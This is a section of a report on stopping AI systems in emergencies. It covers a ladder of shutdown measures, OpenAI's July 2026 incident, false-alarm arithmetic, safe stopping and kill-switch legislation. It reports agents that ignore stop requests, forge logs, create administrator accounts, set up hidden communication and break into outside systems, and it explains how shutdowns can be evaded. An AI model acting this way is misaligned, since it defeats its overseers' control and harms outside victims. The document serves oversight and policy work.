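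STPA also has a limit unrelated to adaptation. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used it where everyone agrees what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane crash. People readily agree that an agent shouldn't break into a stranger's computer, but they don't agree on when a sympathetic reply becomes flattery, and no network setting or approval step can enforce a standard that nobody has defined. For failures like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, companies still have to rely mainly on training and testing, so they still need to find out what the model has learned.

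## Stopping a running system in an emergency

When other safeguards have failed, somebody has to stop a system that is already doing harm. How they can stop it depends on where it is running and who controls the equipment, although the politicians' term "kill switch" suggests a single device. Stopping the system can also cause damage.

Stopping a model is easiest when its developer owns the servers. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who thinks a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He believes local stops could have been enough for the incidents known by September 2026, but considers stopping a system everywhere in the world almost impossible.

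### From one credential to the power supply

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange the options as a ladder that ends with the least precise and most costly. With the ending of single runs added, it looks like this:

| Way of stopping | Who controls it | What it disrupts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials or disconnect the agent | Developer, cloud provider | Any other program that shares those credentials or connections | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
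| End the run | Whoever operates the agent | One task, perhaps half finished | Other runs and scheduled jobs carry on |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Every customer who uses the model | Copies are running on equipment the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | Everyone else's work at the site | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
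| Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet and data-centre companies | All traffic to and from the site | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | The whole site | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent is using computers abroad |

None of these methods should rely on the agent's cooperation, since some models have ignored requests to stop.

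Action at each level can also be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that a network company can block one address or many, and that a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to cut off that customer's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which several companies would have to coordinate.

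Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to know, before they order a stop, where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Officials also need a way to check that the stop worked. Finding the right person to call can take longer than disconnecting a server, so companies and officials should work out as much of this as possible before an emergency.

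Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which the less disruptive methods fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates credentials for itself. The firm can't revoke them all because nobody has a complete list. The model's developer can't help because it has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The agent also supplies false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The remaining ways to stop the agent are through the data centre, the network companies and the electricity supply.

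Cutting the electricity is an unreliable way to stop a running system. Data centres have backup power, which in two recent events kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Investigators might also struggle to find the right building, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one and can happen at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Even a fast cut would probably fail if the agent could move to other computers before anyone issued the order.

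The methods can also fail together. A developer might be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system might have compromised the tools for stopping it, or officials might not agree in time that there is an emergency. In an accident, all four failures would coincide only by bad luck. But Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system working against its operators could cause all four, for example by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown. The ladder is therefore safest when at least one level relies on equipment and information that the system can't reach.

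Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Officials could then stop a runaway system without having to reach it, by ceasing to send the message. However, any fault in the message service would also cause a shutdown. If the service worked 99.99% of the time, each chip would still be idle for about 53 minutes a year, and all of them might be idle at the same time.

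### A restart without a diagnosis

Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had already stopped and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations once. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about activity on the company's research network. Staff traced it to an evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

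Late on 4 July, the agents used the component so heavily that it became unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the component offline, revoked the agents' credentials and spent two days adding restrictions before resuming the evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents were communicating again by a new route, and by 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face.

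OpenAI had fixed weaknesses in the component without learning why the agents were exploiting them. Many agents still had impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI reports that the managers responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. It also reports that the agents that restored communication had been trained when an earlier message board was available. If that training taught them to look for one, repairing the component could not have removed the habit.

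Stopping a system gives investigators time, but the trouble may return if the conditions that caused it are still there at the restart. OpenAI could have restarted a few hundred agents and watched them closely before launching tens of thousands. Such a trial might have missed the problem, since the message board grew as more agents found it, but even one agent asking strangers for help would have been a useful warning.

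Wijk and colleagues also could not establish why many of the runs stopped early on 12 July, including a large share of two batches that had started at different times. A person, a time limit or a technical fault might have been responsible. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the attack until 20 July, so the end of these runs does not show that the company could detect and stop such an attack.

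The deliberate shutdown began on 20 July and took nine days. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and blocked anyone from running it, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and cut off network access. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI controlled the hardware and wanted the models off, yet it initially overlooked this version. An outside regulator would probably find it harder to list every version that was running.

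Ending a run also doesn't remove what the agent left behind. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. After a shutdown, a company should check for leftover accounts, files and credentials before it restarts anything.

### False alarms and the trigger

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a law can authorise an emergency shutdown in one sentence, but people also need to know what evidence should trigger it. Real emergencies are rare, so even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms.

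Suppose a company's agents work for 100,000 agent-days, where an agent-day is one agent working for one day, and 5 of those days contain a real incident. A detector catches 95% of the real incidents and wrongly fires on 0.1% of the other days:

real incidents caught = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false stops = 99,995 × 0.001 ≈ 100

share of stops that are justified = 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 100) ≈ 4.5%

Fewer than 1 stop in 20 is justified. Catching every real incident would raise that share only to 4.8%. For half of the stops to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 21,000. Staff who see about twenty false alarms for every real one may start to assume the next alarm is false too.

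Even with about 21 false stops for each real one, the company should still act on the detector's alarms when the harm a stop prevents in a real incident is more than 21 times the cost of a needless stop. If pausing one agent for ten minutes costs $5, the pause is worthwhile when it would prevent more than about $105 of damage in a real incident. If shutting down a data centre costs $10 million, the shutdown is worthwhile only when it would prevent more than about $210 million of damage.

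The company should therefore respond to a first alarm with a step that causes little disruption and can be reversed, such as freezing the agent and holding its pending actions while a second check uses different evidence. If the second check confirms 90% of the real incidents and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, about 4.3 real incidents and 5 false alarms remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms are justified. A broader measure, such as ending related runs or revoking shared credentials, then makes much more sense.

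The second check would also lead the company to wrongly release an agent in about one in ten of the real incidents that the detector had caught. The calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent.

The first step should automatically stop all the agent's activity. A person can then take an hour to decide whether to shut down a data centre, which would be too long if the agent were still running. A warning alone would give a hostile agent time to prepare for the next step. When an incident could do severe damage within minutes, the company may have to skip the milder measures, and it should decide beforehand which incidents those are. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

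### When stopping does harm

Stopping a driverless car can go wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car standing in traffic may cause another collision. But Cruise's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect the person under the car, so the car pulled over with the person still underneath. California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions. The right response depended on information the software lacked, so a rule to always pull over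 was unsafe. Always staying put would also be unsafe, because the car might be on a motorway or a railway crossing.

Waymo's driverless taxis caused problems by standing still in the streets during San Francisco's blackout of 20 December 2025. About 130,000 customers lost power, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. The taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said afterwards that the blackout had caused a surge of these requests and that the resulting delays had added to congestion. Some of the stationary cars blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service.

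A fleet of self-driving cars can block a city if many of them stop at once to wait for advice from remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 3. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by 15 a minute and reaches 300 after twenty minutes. A company whose AI agents stop and ask for approval could have the same problem, because one event may make thousands of them ask at once. The company needs to decide what an agent should do when nobody answers.

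An agent halfway through a task is in a safe state when nothing it has started will do further harm, even if nobody touches the system for hours. Ending the agent's own run may not be enough, because agents it launched, jobs it scheduled and orders it placed can continue without it. The unfinished work may also be dangerous in itself.

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 patient records to a clinic's new computer system, and someone stops it after 6,000. If the agent deletes each old record before saving the new one, the stop may destroy a patient's history. If it saves first and deletes afterwards, no record is lost, but a doctor who looks in only one system won't find thousands of the patients. A better design deletes nothing until software outside the agent has checked the complete copy. The clinic can keep using the old system until then, so a stop at any moment is safe.

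Some tasks can't work like that. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines distinguishes an immediate stop, which cuts the power, from a controlled stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. An immediate stop suits a saw, but a robot arm holding a heavy load may need a controlled one. Similarly, a payment program may need a few seconds to complete or cancel a transfer.

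An agent suspected of misbehaving should not manage its own controlled stop, because that would give it more time with the access that made it dangerous. Separate software should complete or reverse the current step, and keep the agent's records and a copy of its state for investigators.

### What the law requires so far

Several governments have rules or proposals about stopping AI systems, though few of these are in force. At the beginning of December 2026, the main ones were:

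| Rule or proposal | What it provides on stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers of high-risk systems must be able to halt them safely | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's order of 18 September | Asked officials for advice on a kill switch | Advice published on 18 November, with no new duty yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems | Introduced in the House on 23 July, and still in committee in September |
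| S. 5417 | Would require a kill switch | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | Would require a kill switch | Introduced in the House on 24 September |

Article 14 applies to systems that the EU classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The people who oversee these systems must be able to halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This wording suits the vehicle cases because it requires a safe stop as well as a fast one. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. Many general-purpose agents, including some that could do serious damage, will fall outside the high-risk category.

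California is considering a kill switch for advanced AI models but does not yet require one. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency had to consider options including a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models and continuing checks by an independent organisation that the switch works. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

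The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

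Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which has sponsors from both parties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, apparently S. 5417, shares its name with a bill from Representative Tom Kean. In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

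Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, takes a less direct approach. It would have the US standards agency, NIST, write standards for controlling AI agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). This could be useful, since Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

### The case for a mandatory switch

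The main argument for a legal duty is that companies have weak incentives to stop their own systems. A company that shuts down a model loses customers and falls behind its competitors, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on people outside the company. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned", even where a switch would be trivial to build. If every developer had to maintain a switch and prove that it worked, no company would put itself at a disadvantage by having one. Legal liability could also improve the incentives. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for the attacks by its agents.

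Requiring companies to test their shutdown switch may be more useful than only requiring them to have one. In July 2026, OpenAI was able to switch off its models, but it needed nine days to find every version. A yearly drill might have revealed that an entry was missing from its list. Inspectors could also check how long a stop takes and whether it leaves unfinished work in a safe state.

The July incident also shows that having a switch doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation but decided that they didn't need to. To overrule them, an official with the power to do so would have needed to know about the alarm. California currently gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the alarm had counted as one, and the period had started that day, OpenAI would have had until 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was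 already under way. Under the 48-hour limit that the state's experts now recommend, the deadline would have been 29 June. But a deadline helps only if the company recognises the incident as critical, so California is right to consider widening the definition to include more cases of lost control.

### Authority, abuse and dependence

The objection about authority is that lawmakers have not settled who may order a shutdown or on what grounds. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The false-alarm calculation supports their concern, since an official who may act on any sign of danger will order many needless shutdowns. Requiring proof first may delay the order until it is too late.

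On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown of both models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

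That case makes the fear of abuse hard to dismiss, whether or not the order was justified. A government could use a broad shutdown power to punish a company it disliked or to cut off foreign customers during a trade dispute. A narrow law might reduce this risk by replacing improvised uses of export rules with a defined emergency, a time limit and quick review by a judge. California's idea of acting only when a company refuses is a sensible limit, but it would not help if the company didn't know it had a problem.

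Criminals and hostile governments could abuse a switch too. Anyone who stole the credentials for a national shutdown system could turn off services for millions of people, and the agents of July 2026 were good at finding credentials. Requiring two people in separate organisations to approve a broad shutdown would make this harder but would add some delay. A narrow switch inside one company is a less attractive target.

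Some critics doubt that the danger is real. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats an AI that changes the passwords on its servers and locks out its controllers as science fiction. But part of this scenario has already happened. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves, although they never locked the company out.

Dependence may be the hardest objection to answer because it grows with time. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model, shutting it down could do more harm than the incident. In the earlier example, a needless stop cost $10 million, and the alarm justified stopping the system only if the incident would do more than $210 million of damage. If dependence raises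 the cost of a needless stop to $100 million, that threshold rises to $2.1 billion, so officials will tolerate much worse behaviour before they act.

Organisations can limit the disruption from a shutdown by having staff, older software or a different model ready to take over essential work. A backup model would not help if it ran in the same data centre as the first and the operator had to close the building. If a company switched a model off for an hour as a drill, its customers would find out which of their services can't run without it.
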